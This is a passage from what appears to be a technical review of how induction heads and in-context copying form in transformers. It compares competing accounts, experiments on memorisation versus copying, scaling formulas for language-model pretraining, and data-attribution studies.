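The numerator of R is the strength of the strongest positional pair, and the denominator is the strength that all the trigger pairs share. The division by $\ell$ reflects diluted attention. R is 1 if every sequence has the same length, 0.27 if $\ell$ is drawn evenly from 3 to 8, and 0.20 if it is drawn evenly from 10 to 15.

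Ignoring constants, with two triggers and $\ell$ always 3, the positional pair has a strength of 1/9, or 0.111, and each trigger pair has half that. If $\ell$ varies from 3 to 8, the strongest positional pair drops to 0.019 but each trigger pair drops only to 0.038, so the trigger pairs become stronger. Networks trained on these two datasets showed the same reversal in their attention weights.

According to the theorem, the network's behavior changes at a value of R proportional to one over the number of triggers. Below this threshold, the network copies correctly wherever the triggers are, even in sequences longer than any it trained on, up to the model's maximum length. Above it, the network fails on some sequences. If the threshold were exactly 1/10 for ten triggers, data with stretches starting at length 1 would need about 12,400 different lengths to reach it, while data starting at length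 10 would need only 17. Longer sequences take more computation to process, and Kawata and colleagues calculate that the mixture requiring the least computation uses lengths up to the number of triggers, each with a probability proportional to its length.

Their experiments test a narrower claim than the theorem, because they move the first trigger but keep the total length within the trained range. Accuracy on these sequences rose as the training lengths became more varied, and with more triggers it took more variety to reach the same accuracy. Many errors matched a shortcut: some networks gave the token at the halfway point, and others the token at the position where the shortest training sequences had their output. A three-layer transformer with no ready-made buffer, trained in the ordinary way, showed the same trend with a more gradual switch. These runs stopped once accuracy on the training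 distribution passed 90%, so they show which rule the network learns first but not whether the head would later replace the shortcut.

Once the shortcut is fully learned, though, no error remains on the training data for the head to learn from. The competition account describes the same situation below K*, with the number of classes in place of the number of lengths, because the shortcut is also a table with one entry per case. The table requires absolute position information. With purely relative positions, the query would not contain the information needed to identify the length, so the shortcut would probably fail on part of the training data once lengths varied. Kawata and colleagues leave that case open.

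Masked language models, which fill in missing words, offer a loose parallel. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) found that when these models could not develop attention patterns that follow grammar, they adopted an alternative strategy. The paper interprets this as competition between the two.

### When an early rule helps

In a transformer with softmax attention, Reddy's guessing rule and the frequency rule are the same computation. The query attends evenly to the context, and the output layer predicts from the resulting average. The labels in each of Reddy's contexts appear equally often, so predicting by frequency means guessing evenly among the labels present. Since the rule is the same, the disagreement must come from the tasks or from how the researchers removed the rule.

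Reddy's intervention, which puts every label in every context, completely removes the initial slope on read-out strength. The balanced labels in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* do the same, and in both cases many runs never learned to copy. Edelman and colleagues' intervention leaves part of the slope in place. If both tokens repeat themselves with probability a, the next token equals the one two places before it with probability a² + (1 − a)², which averages 2/3 over all values of a. A network that reads out the average of a short context is still right more often than chance, so read-out strength can grow from the first step. Their networks no longer had the plateau, but they kept some of the initial slope that the head needs according to Reddy's account.

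The simpler rule also strengthens the head's learning signal in one task and weakens it in the other. With 32 possible labels and eight in the context, an untrained network puts 7/32 of its probability on wrong labels from the context, the mistakes that only the head can correct. Once the network has learned to guess among the context labels, that share is 7/8, so the gradient for telling them apart is four times as large. With two tokens, there are no absent candidates to rule out, and the frequency rule only makes the network right more often. It lowers the average probability on the wrong token from 50% to 39%, which leaves the head somewhat less error to learn from. That reduction seems too small to cause a long plateau by itself.

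| Early rule | Weights it needs | Error left in training | Effect on the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing among context labels | positive read-out strength, as in the head | large, and concentrated where the head can help | helps |
| Token frequencies, two tokens | positive read-out strength; in the model without softmax, also attention to the current token | moderate | probably some delay |
| Halfway position | read-out strength, plus position scores that compete with matching | none | can keep it from taking over |
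| Memorised labels | separate weights, by assumption | none once complete | can prevent it |

The error that a simpler rule leaves on the training data largely determines whether the head eventually forms, and the overlap between the weights used by the rule and the head affects how soon. Whether the rule works on new data has no direct influence, because only errors on the training data change the weights. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, networks that copied the most frequent value began to recover late in training only because a few training sequences contradicted that rule.

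### Experiments that would separate the explanations

For Markov chains, this confound can be removed by replacing the repeat probabilities a and b of each ordinary chain with their average. This removes the difference in frequencies but leaves the correlation between neighbours unchanged. If networks still form the head much sooner on the new chains than on the ordinary ones, the frequency rule does delay it. If most of the advantage disappears, the earlier speed-up came from the stronger dependence between neighbours.

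A second experiment would supply the frequency rule from outside. Starting at the first training step, it would add the logarithm of each token's frequency in the context to the output scores. This would remove the same error without the network using any weights for the rule. If the delay persisted, the cause would be the missing error. If it disappeared, the cause would be the rule's pull on the first layer.

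Restricting the output in the same way, to the eight labels in the context, would test Reddy's explanation directly. The network would start with the simpler rule, guessing among those labels, already in place. But in the nested-logit formula the restriction also removes the slope that makes read-out strength grow, so the loss becomes the one for L = N, and many runs should fail. If they succeed instead, the network benefits from having fewer candidates, and the growth of read-out strength matters less than Reddy's account holds.

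The missing test for the positional shortcut is to train far beyond 90% accuracy with a small share of sequences whose two stretches differ in length. If the only obstacle is that the shortcut leaves little error to learn from, the head should form after a wait roughly inversely proportional to that share. A much longer wait would suggest that the attention scores are also an obstacle. Once the shortcut has concentrated attention on the halfway position, the position the head needs gets almost none, so the gradient towards it is small.

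## Whether the memorising and copying circuits are independent

The competition account treats memorising and copying as separate circuits linked only through the loss. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* relies on this assumption to calculate K*. If the two circuits share weights, or if one helps the other to form, the calculation is incomplete.

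Musat and colleagues provide good evidence for separate memorising and copying circuits in a network with two attention layers. They did not build this separation into their equations, yet the memorising pathway that strengthened bypassed both attention layers. But memorising is unusually easy in that network, and harder memorising tasks have produced less clear-cut results.

### Copying fades even without weight decay

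Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained the 12-layer network of Chan and colleagues for much longer, usually 50 million steps. Chan and colleagues had stopped after 500,000 steps, before copying reached its peak. The data had 1,600 classes with 20 drawings each, and every sequence was bursty, so either copying or memorising could solve the whole task. Accuracy on the copying test rose and then declined, while the training loss kept falling and accuracy on the memorising test rose slowly.

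The test characters were never paired with the test's labels in training, so a memorised answer can hardly override copying. The decline therefore probably means that copying itself got weaker.

The researchers then varied the data and the network:

| Change | Peak of copying | Decline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More classes | higher | slower |
| More drawings per class, from 10 to 20 | higher | faster |
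| 1,600 classes with 160 drawings each, instead of 12,800 with 20 | lower | faster |
| Skewed class frequencies, α = 1 | much later | slower |
| Skewed class frequencies, α = 2 | copying never appears | none |
| Items taken from a language model's token vectors | lower | sooner |
| More layers | no consistent change | about the same |
| Wider residual stream | higher | slower |

The competition account predicts the effect of class count, since more classes take longer to memorise. But adding classes only delayed the decline in copying. Only L2 regularisation, a penalty much like weight decay, seemed to prevent it. With a moderate penalty, copying lasted until the end of the runs, and the small gain in memorising faded instead. With a penalty above 0.0001, copying faded again and memorising did not develop. The researchers infer that copying needs smaller weights than memorising, which fits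 the argument in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that a memorised table becomes more complex with every class.

In the one-layer model copying fades only under weight decay, but in the 12-layer network it faded without any regularisation. Decay matters in the same places in both networks. In the larger one, applying it only to the attention layers did not preserve copying, while applying it only to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder helped. But nothing in the one-layer equations could remove copying without decay, so some other interaction must cause the fading in the larger network.

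The effect of width suggests what that interaction might be. Singh and colleagues trained networks of different widths on data that only copying could solve, and others on data that only memorising could solve. Extra width consistently helped memorising but not copying. Yet wider networks kept the copying strategy longer. If the training loss were the only link between the circuits, they should have lost it sooner, because better memorising would leave copying less error to learn from. The researchers suggest that the circuits compete for room in the residual stream, and that a wider stream eases this competition. The advantage for memorising may not carry over exactly to the main runs, though, because they used different sequences.

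### What takes over from copying

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) investigates the cause in a smaller network that also lost its ability to copy. The network had two attention layers of eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. Each sequence contained two characters with their labels, then a query of the same class as one of them. There were 12,800 classes, each with its own label.

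They found that pure memorising did not replace copying. When the query's label was missing from the context, the network chose correctly among the 12,800 labels only 0.08% of the time, even after a run 16 times the standard length. When the label was present but stood next to the wrong character, the network chose it over the other label in the context 98.7% of the time. In this strategy, which the researchers call context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), the weights store which label goes with the query's class, but the network can give that label only if the context contains it.

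To see which strategy was dominant, they swapped the two labels in the context, so that copying gave one answer and CIWL the other. Copying was dominant early in training. Between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, both strategies were present, and the balance shifted steadily towards CIWL.

Second-layer heads carry out the strategy. The query attends to the label that was paired with its class in training, regardless of which character is now beside that label, and the head copies the label to the output. When the researchers set a head's attention by hand, the output followed the attention almost perfectly.

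This kind of memorising depends on the context, whereas the classifier in the competition account uses only the query. Nguyen and Reddy's experiments could hardly have revealed the difference, because with two labels and 100 pairs per sequence, the remembered label was almost always in the context.

### A second layer that serves both strategies

CIWL and copying use the same second layer. While the network copies, each label in the first layer attends to the character before it, as in any induction head. As CIWL takes over, the labels attend to themselves instead.

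Singh and colleagues showed that the change of strategy happens in the first layer by combining weights from different points in one training run. Putting the final second layer into earlier versions of the network hardly changed their behaviour, as long as those versions came after the initial plateau. When they kept the first layer from one point and took the second layer from later points, the network's behaviour stayed the same.

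The researchers think the second layer can serve both strategies because its query matches the same kind of record in each. In copying, the record beside a label describes the character that precedes it. In CIWL, the first layer seems to turn the label into a typical representation of its class, which the query then matches. They could not verify this directly, but the second layer clearly depends on the first. Accuracy on the CIWL test fell from 98.7% to 57.5% when they removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, and to 59.3% when they removed its contribution to the values. A one-layer network learned CIWL just as well, so the task does not require this dependence.

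In terms of the three strengths, matching and read-out appear to serve both strategies, and only previous-token strength belongs to copying alone.

### How the later strategy speeds up the earlier one

To test whether CIWL helps copying as well as competing with it, the researchers trained networks on sequences that gave the characters new labels every time, so that only copying worked. These networks got stuck on a long plateau, whereas copying had appeared quickly on the ordinary data, where CIWL also worked.

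They then repeated the copying-only training with the second layer and output weights taken from the end of an ordinary run and held fixed. Copying now formed fast. But those weights came from a network that had once copied, and its earlier copying might have shaped them. So they trained another network on data that only CIWL could solve and reused its second layer instead. Copying formed only with weights taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into this training.

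A likely reason is that both strategies end by copying a label from the context to the output. Training on CIWL strengthens this copying step before the rest of the induction head exists, much as guessing among the context labels does in Reddy's account. After too much training on CIWL alone, the second layer probably becomes too specialised for the copying circuit to use.

When the researchers switched the CIWL-only network to ordinary sequences, copying appeared for a while if they switched early in training but never appeared if they switched late. The competition account would predict the late result, since a finished CIWL circuit leaves little error for copying to reduce.

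CIWL helps copying more than copying helps CIWL. Blocking previous-token attention throughout training prevented copying but barely changed the development of CIWL. To test whether copying depends on lucky starting weights, the researchers disabled, from the first training step, the three first-layer heads that had supported copying in the original run. Copying still appeared, slightly later.

### A model with shared parts

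Singh and colleagues extended the toy model from the clamping experiments, in which the loss depends on a product of vectors, to two strategies. Reduced to one number per vector, their loss is

$$\text{loss}=\big[(1-abc)^2+\mu\big]\,(1-dbc)^2+\alpha\,a^2d^2$$

Here a is the part that only copying uses, d is the part that only CIWL uses, and b and c are the shared parts. The constant μ is the error that remains when copying is complete, and α is the penalty for keeping both a and d. Because the two bracketed terms are multiplied, either strategy lowers the loss, but only CIWL can bring it to zero. In the full model, d has 160 components and a, b and c have 20 each, which makes CIWL slower to learn.

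Suppose that copying has formed, so a, b and c are all near 1, and d starts to grow. With μ and α both at 0.1, as in the paper's simulations, and b and c held at 1, the best value of a changes as follows:

| CIWL's own part, d | Best value of copying's own part, a | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.048 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.029 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loss keeps falling along the path from copying to memorising, so gradient descent can make the switch without crossing a barrier. Most of the decline in copying comes late. Copying disappears even though the formula has no weight decay, because it leaves some error and because the two strategies need the first layer for different things.

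The researchers built the sharing and the competition into the model after observing them, so it is not surprising that the model reproduces the rise and fall of copying. In the simulations, CIWL also got briefly worse as copying formed. This is better evidence for the model, because the researchers then found the same effect in the transformer's loss.

In the model, if μ is zero, copying reaches the lowest possible loss, so training does not move the network away from it. In the ordinary data, the query and its match in the context are usually different drawings of the same character, which makes matching imprecise, whereas the remembered label never varies. The researchers tested the prediction by using the same drawing for the query and its match. Copying then lasted to the end of training, both in the small network and in a 12-layer network like the one from 2023.

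This helps explain why more drawings per class made copying peak higher but then decline more steeply. Variation across the dataset slows memorising, which favours copying at first, but variation between the query and its match leaves copying with an error it cannot remove. In Nguyen and Reddy's data, every item is identical each time it appears, so copying has no such error. That may be why their network kept copying unless weight decay was stronger on the attention layer.

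It is less certain how far the sharing extends to other networks. Without feed-forward layers, the small network has to keep most of its remembered labels in attention heads, which makes overlap with copying much more likely. The main pattern remained when the researchers added feed-forward layers, but copying faded and then came back when each class had only five drawings. In the two-layer network, copying emerged with a learned vector for each position but not with two other position codes. The researchers did not trace the circuits of the 12-layer network.

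### Two thresholds on Markov chains

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, by Gibson, Cui and Reddy, tests whether the memorising and copying circuits are separate in a two-layer network with feed-forward layers. They drew K random tables of transition probabilities between ten tokens, kept them fixed, and generated each training sequence from one of them. The network can estimate the probabilities from the sequence with a statistical induction head, which also works for new tables, or it can recognise which of the K tables produced the sequence and recall that table from its weights. Recognising a known table takes fewer tokens than estimating a new one, so memorising can reach a lower loss.

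To find the circuits, the researchers replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. The better of two memorising circuits begins with attention to the previous token, as the induction head does. A feed-forward layer then encodes each pair of neighbouring tokens, the second attention layer averages these codes over the sequence, and a second feed-forward layer combines the average with the current token to recall the right probabilities. When the researchers moved this average from one sequence into another, the predictions followed the table that generated the first sequence. The memorising and copying circuits here share the first attention layer and differ in the second, the reverse of the 2025 network.

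The first threshold is at about 94 tables. There, copying competes with a cruder memorising circuit, which recognises tables by how often each token occurs and does not need previous-token attention. The network forms an induction head above the threshold but only memorises below it. Of 64 networks near the threshold that differed only in their random seed, some formed the head early and the rest had not formed it after 50,000 steps. Nguyen and Reddy's networks split similarly near K*.

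Gibson and colleagues explain the sharp split with a gate θ between the two circuits' predictions:

$$\hat\pi=\theta\,\hat\pi_{\text{copy}}+(1-\theta)\,\hat\pi_{\text{mem}}$$

The gate moves towards whichever circuit gives the correct token the higher probability. The copying circuit's gradient contains the factor θ and the memorising circuit's contains 1 − θ, so the circuit that falls behind also learns more slowly.

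This slows the lagging circuit more than competition through leftover error does. Suppose both circuits initially give the correct token a probability of 10%, and θ is ½. When memorising reaches 20%, the gate drops to 0.1 and the gradient on the copying circuit falls to about a tenth of its initial value, although memorising is still wrong most of the time. If the circuits' scores added up, as in the one-layer model, copying would still learn at nearly 90% of its initial speed. With a fast gate, a small early lead can therefore determine the outcome, even if the other circuit would eventually have done better. The gate is a simplification, since the transformer has no single weight that plays this role.

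Two interventions support the idea that the relative speed of learning to copy and to memorise sets the first threshold. In one, the researchers cut the gradient on previous-token attention to a tenth without changing what the network computes. This slowed copying and roughly doubled the threshold. Limited capacity cannot explain this effect, because the intervention leaves the network's capacity unchanged. In the other, they gave the second feed-forward layer the identity of the table that had produced the sequence, which sped up memorising and raised the threshold about tenfold.

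The researchers also checked that slowing copying did not change how fast the model memorised, and that speeding up memorising did not change how fast it learned to copy. This is good evidence that each intervention affected only the circuit it was meant to affect. It is weaker evidence about how the circuits interact near the threshold, because the researchers tested memorising with few tables and copying with many, conditions in which one circuit easily dominates.

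Above the first threshold, the induction head forms but later gives way to the better memorising circuit, unless there are more than about 7,000 tables. The time until this happens grows roughly as

$$(7{,}000-K)^{-2}$$

By this formula, copying lasts about four times as long with 4,000 tables as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation. A second estimate, based on the share of tables each network had memorised, gives about 5,000.

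The second threshold probably reflects limited capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that recalls the probabilities lowered the threshold tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that encodes the pairs changed little. The threshold also rose steeply with the number of dimensions available for the average. This suggests that wider networks should eventually lose copying over a larger range of class counts, but in the 2023 experiments wider networks lost it more slowly. Both could be true, because a wider network could take longer to lose copying and still end up without it.

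### Where the assumption holds

When the network can store its memories in feed-forward layers and the rival circuit does not depend on the same attention pattern as copying, treating the two circuits as independent is a good approximation for predicting whether copying forms. Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer network meets both conditions, as does the two-layer network on Markov chains near its first threshold. In both networks, speeding up or slowing down one circuit moves the threshold in the expected direction.

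Treating the two circuits as independent is a poor approximation once copying has formed. In the Markov-chain network, the memorising circuit that eventually dominates uses the same previous-token step as the induction head. In the 2025 network, the strategies share the second layer and compete for the first. The 12-layer results also suggest competition, but they are based on the network's behaviour rather than traced circuits, so they do not show which parts overlap.

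With thousands of labels and no feed-forward layers, the independence assumption already fails while copying is forming, because CIWL makes the induction head form sooner. Nguyen and Reddy measured how long copying takes to form on data that the network could not memorise. In a network where memorising helps copying, this would overestimate the time, and the calculated K* would be too high. Repeating their measurement in the 2025 network would show by how much.

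## Whether the accounts predict induction heads in language models

Most of the small tasks require one answer per sequence, and copying always gives the right one. A language model has to predict every token of a text, and copying helps with some of those predictions while memorised patterns help with others. The amount of repetition also depends on the writer. The accounts may therefore be wrong about both when induction heads form in language models trained on real text and what data they need.

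### Formation point, batch size and context size

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on a billion tokens of English web pages. The smallest had two layers and 50 million weights, and the largest had 24 layers and 350 million. They varied the batch size (the number of sequences used for each weight update) from 4 to 512 and the context size (the number of tokens in each sequence) from 4 to 2,048.

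To detect the head, they used a repeated string of random tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had. The prefix-matching score is the average attention from tokens in the second copy to the token after their earlier occurrence. The best head's score stays low for a while, climbs steeply and then levels off. They fitted three straight segments to this curve and took the first bend as the formation point.

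With S for the batch size and C for the context size, the number of updates before the head forms is approximately

$$\text{updates}\approx\frac{573{,}000}{S^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

The fit covers 35 models, 29 of their own and six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The estimated exponent for model size was −0.003, so they left size out. The fit also excludes contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens, which never produced an induction head.

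For Pythia, which trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens at a time, the denominator is 13 × 113, or about 1,470. The formula therefore puts formation at 390 updates, or about 820 million tokens. On models not used to fit it, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of updates. But the exponents depend on how formation is measured. When Aoyama and colleagues defined it by how often the model completed a repeated pair correctly, they got exponents of 0.59 for batch size and 0.80 for context size.

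The accounts predict the same number of updates regardless of batch size, because their equations follow the average gradient over all possible data, which a very large batch approximates. The measurements approach this limit as batches grow. With 1,024 tokens per sequence, the head took about 3,200 updates to form at 16 sequences per batch, 970 at 128 and 810 at 512. Gradient noise probably delays the head at smaller batch sizes, but the equations don't give the size of the delay.

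### Fewer updates but more tokens

In the small tasks, longer contexts delay the head. In the experiments on text, the head formed after fewer updates when the context was longer. The table shows runs with 16 sequences per batch, averaged over three random starts:

| Context size | Updates, by the formula | Updates, measured | Tokens, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
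| 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |

Part of the disagreement comes from whether training is measured in updates or tokens. A longer context puts more tokens into each update, so the head can form after fewer updates but more tokens. According to the formula, doubling the context cuts the updates needed by about 35% and increases the tokens needed by 30%. Measured in tokens, longer contexts delay the head in models trained on text as well as in the small tasks.

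The unit does not explain everything, because the formula also predicts fewer updates for longer contexts when every update contains the same number of tokens. It predicts 2,800 updates for 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens and 4,000 for 64 sequences of 256. In Zucchet and colleagues' recall task, training instead took many more steps with longer sequences.

A longer sequence in the recall task adds distractors but still has only one answer to predict, whereas longer text also adds repetition. In the web pages, 17% of the tokens in a 64-token context had already occurred in that context, compared with 46% in a 1,024-token context. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that more tokens per update and more repetition make the induction head form earlier, while the difficulty of finding the right token among many delays it. They expect the two benefits to level off, after which the delay should dominate.

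The table fits this suggestion. Going from 64 to 256 tokens cuts the number of updates to a third, but going from 1,024 to 2,048 cuts it by only about a tenth. The formula uses the same exponent for all lengths, so it underestimates the last row by more than a third. The researchers say that the formula may hold only for contexts short enough that dilution does not yet dominate, and that they have not shown that dilution causes late formation at long contexts.

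The learning-rate warm-up probably exaggerates the advantage of long contexts. Every run covered a billion tokens, and the learning rate rose gradually over the first 1% of updates, so the warm-up lasted about 9,800 updates with 64-token contexts and 300 with 2,048-token contexts.

### Frequency and reliability

Burstiness has no direct counterpart in text because text has no designated query. Aoyama and colleagues replace it with two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before.

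In the sequence A B C D A B E F, the item-label pair A B occurs twice. The second A and the second B are repeats, so the frequency is 2/8 by the paper's own definition, although the paper prints 1/8. B follows A both times, but C follows the first B and E follows the second, so the reliability is 1/2. If no pair occurs twice, both quantities are zero. Burstiness in Chan and colleagues' sense therefore raises frequency and reliability together. Further copies mostly raise frequency, because items follow labels in no fixed order, which keeps reliability near 1/2.

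To vary the two separately, the researchers generated text from the bigram statistics of the web pages and forced the second half of each 64-token sequence to have a chosen frequency and reliability. They trained 60 models this way. Heads formed above a fairly sharp boundary, which they fitted as

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

On this line, the predicted prefix-matching score is one half. The sequence A B C D A B E F has a frequency of 0.25 and a reliability of 0.5. At that frequency, the boundary is at a reliability of 0.26, so data with these statistics should produce an induction head. The required reliability rises to 0.37 if only a tenth of the tokens are repeats, and to 0.89 if only a hundredth are.

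Reliability matters more than frequency. The fitted score is 0.99 with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but 0.07 with the two values swapped, even though 9% of the tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense because, at a reliability of 0.1, a head that copies after every repeated token is wrong nine times out of ten. The accounts mostly leave out the effect of wrong copies, since in the item-label and recall tasks the copied answer is always right when the query's class is in the context.

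Aoyama and colleagues also used artificial bigram tables, varying the distribution of token frequencies (uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian) and whether the next token depended on the current one. In some tables, tokens also fell into categories with similar successors. With frequency and reliability both at 0.1, no table produced an induction head. With both at 0.9, heads formed with every table in which the next token depended on the current one. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, only the Zipfian table with categories produced a head. Skewed token frequencies therefore seem to help heads form in marginal cases, which fits the finding of Zucchet and colleagues that repetition across samples speeds up learning.

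When the next token did not depend on the current one, the attention score showed no induction head, even with both quantities at 0.9. Other measures did show copying in these models, so the models may have copied by a different mechanism that the researchers have not identified.

### Ordinary text lies below the boundary

The boundary's numerical values do not carry over to real text. In 64-token stretches of the web pages, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. On the fitted line, induction heads need a reliability of about 0.30 at that frequency, yet they formed in models trained on these stretches.

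The likely reason is that repetition in real text is uneven, whereas the generator gave every repeated token the same chance of keeping its successor. In a news article, the second half of an unusual surname follows the first half almost every time, while the words after "the" keep changing. A model can learn to copy after some tokens and not others, as the networks of Bietti and colleagues did with fixed triggers, so copying can work nearly every time on a subset of tokens even when the average is low. The researchers leave token-specific repetition rates to future work.

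Text corpora also differ. The Pile, on which Pythia trained, is a mixture that includes code and scientific papers. At the same length, it has a frequency of 0.34 and a reliability of 0.35, which puts it above the line. Any test of the accounts on text therefore has to consider which corpus is used.

In an experiment on the web pages, Aoyama and colleagues selected the stretches to vary the share containing at least one repeated pair. No head formed when the share was 30%. Larger shares made the score climb faster and higher but did not significantly change the formation point. The results on small tasks predict that more repetition makes the head form earlier. The rank correlation of −0.64 between the share and the formation point is consistent with this, but seven settings are too few to distinguish a modest effect from none.

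### Which training samples build the head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, approached the question from the other direction, by looking for the training samples that contribute most to an existing head. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training sample had slightly more weight. For a sample z with loss ℓ(z), the score is

$$-\nabla f^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z)$$

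Here f measures how strongly the head raises the logit of the correct token in repeated random sequences, and both gradients are taken only with respect to the head's weights. H approximates the curvature of the loss. A sample scores highly if a training step on it would push the head's weights towards better copying.

They applied this to Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights and scored every sample in a window of training around the head's formation. They then retrained the models with roughly the top 10% of samples either removed or duplicated. Removing these samples delayed the head's formation and duplicating them made it form earlier, while doing the same to random samples had hardly any effect. The head's scores eventually reached similar levels in both cases, so these samples affected how quickly the head formed but not whether it formed.

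Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX, code, database rows and repeated meaningless strings. Repetition alone does not account for their effect, because a control set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens and similar predictability and subject matter strengthened the head less than the selected samples did.

The researchers next studied timing. In the 14-million-weight model, the high-scoring samples were spread evenly over the window, although the head's score rose steeply in the middle of it. The researchers then replaced the high-scoring samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-scoring samples from earlier or later steps. These worked too, while random replacements did worse by more than three standard errors. When the researchers randomly excluded 95% of the samples from the updates, the head's score still rose.

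Chen and colleagues conclude that the induction head forms by steady accumulation. On this view, the jump happens once the model has seen enough tokens, and high-influence samples make it happen sooner because each carries more of the relevant signal.

The batch-size formula makes the masking result less surprising. Masking 95% of 1,024 sequences leaves about 51 per update, and GPT-2 models still formed induction heads with only four. The formula predicts that a model trained with this masking from the start would need about three times as many updates to form the heads as one trained on full batches, but less than a sixth as many unmasked tokens.

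### Does steady accumulation fit the accounts?

In all the accounts, a sudden jump arises from data whose statistics stay the same throughout training, without a special batch to trigger it. The swapping experiment is consistent with this and is evidence against the alternative that some rare documents trigger the head's formation when they come up.

The accounts predict that a sample's contribution depends on when it appears. In the nested-logit and diluted-attention equations, the gradient on matching strength is proportional to the current read-out strength, so a document full of repeated strings should contribute much more to the head late in the plateau than early on. The even spread of high-scoring samples does not contradict this, because the published algorithm scores all samples with a single set of weights, which almost guarantees an even spread when the data are shuffled.

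Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that a sample's influence does change during training. They treat a transition as a period when two kinds of solution are both plausible, with probabilities π and 1 − π. The influence of sample i on sample j then includes a term whose size is proportional to

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

where each Δ is how much the average loss on that sample differs between the two solutions. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when both are equally likely and about 0.05 when one has a probability of 95%, so influence should peak in mid-transition, for the samples on which the two solutions differ most.

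In a small linear network trained to classify animals and plants, influence peaked as the network learned each distinction, and the same sample could help at one stage and hurt at another. Briefly leaving out a sample did the most damage when its influence was at its peak. The researchers also report that the influence of tokens in induction patterns changed suddenly at known transitions in language models. This is compatible with the results of Chen and colleagues, because the same documents can be the useful ones throughout training while their usefulness rises and falls.

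The competition account fits the removal experiment well. A language model can't have memorised strings that are new to it, so the theorem of Musat and colleagues implies that the induction head should still form, but late. The associative-memory account helps explain which documents rank highly. In their experiments, Bietti and colleagues found that models learned copying best from repeated tokens that were hard to predict, and long encoded strings inside an XML file are an extreme case of such tokens.

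In pretraining, the model keeps receiving new text, so the threshold number of tokens measures how long it trains before induction heads form. This differs from the similar data threshold of Lavie and colleagues, which comes from comparing networks that have finished training.

These runs also suggest that model size may matter. For Pythia's batch and context size, the formula gives about 390 updates regardless of the number of weights. In the 14-million-weight model, the steep climb began at around step 1,200 and ended at around step 2,000. For the models with 31, 70 and 160 million weights, the windows Chen and colleagues chose to cover the climb ended at about steps 1,200, 1,000 and 800, respectively. Larger models thus seem to have formed the head sooner, at least in this range.

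The two smallest models fall outside the formula's range, and the formula gives the start of the climb, not its end. Chen and colleagues retrained the models partly because the published snapshots of such models are too far apart to follow the transition. The formula's fit to the published Pythia models may therefore have missed a moderate effect of model size. A narrow residual stream might explain the delay. The smallest model has only 128 dimensions for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its token vectors overlap, whereas the accounts assume almost no overlap.

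### Training without a reward for copying

If errors on repeated tokens drive the formation of induction heads, removing those errors from the loss should suppress the heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a billion-weight model in Pythia's configuration on 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile. In their method, Hapax (the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text), the model reads ordinary text, but the loss ignores every token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the context. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens.

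The method leaves the frequency of repeated tokens in the input unchanged but sets their reliability in the loss to zero. After a repeated token, the loss includes only positions where the next token has not followed it before, so copying there is always wrong.

The copying test used random sequences of 25 tokens, repeated. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model predicted the final token correctly 93.7% of the time and the Hapax model 13.3%. A model trained with the same number of masked tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5%, so the drop must come from masking copyable tokens in particular. The Hapax model developed fewer and weaker induction heads and did not show the usual sudden change.

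The Hapax model still did some copying by the end of training, though its accuracy on the random sequences was 66% below the ordinary model's. One source of the remaining signal is near-duplicates, such as "National" with and without a space before it, which are different tokens with similar vectors. A stricter version also masked tokens that completed a pair similar to an earlier one. It removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss and lowered the accuracy by 89%, but it may also have removed useful signal unrelated to copying, so the extra drop is harder to interpret.

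The experiment strongly supports the premise, shared by all the accounts, that the head forms because it lowers the training loss. It does not help to choose between them, because each predicts that the head should not form unless it lowers the loss.

The researchers then tested two kinds of in-context ability. In extractive tasks, the answer appears in the prompt, as in choosing the first word of a list. In abstractive tasks, the model must produce an answer that the examples do not contain, such as "Cairo" for Egypt after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing". On extractive tasks, the Hapax model was worse in all but one of the cases where the difference was statistically significant.

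On 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% accuracy and the Hapax model 19.5%. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples by chance. Excluding examples with the correct answer lowered the ordinary model's accuracy to 15.1% and raised the Hapax model's to 22.1%. On this version of the test, the two models also acquired the ability at about the same point in training. The main results come from a single random seed per condition, and accuracy was low throughout, at 4 to 6% on translation. Models with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

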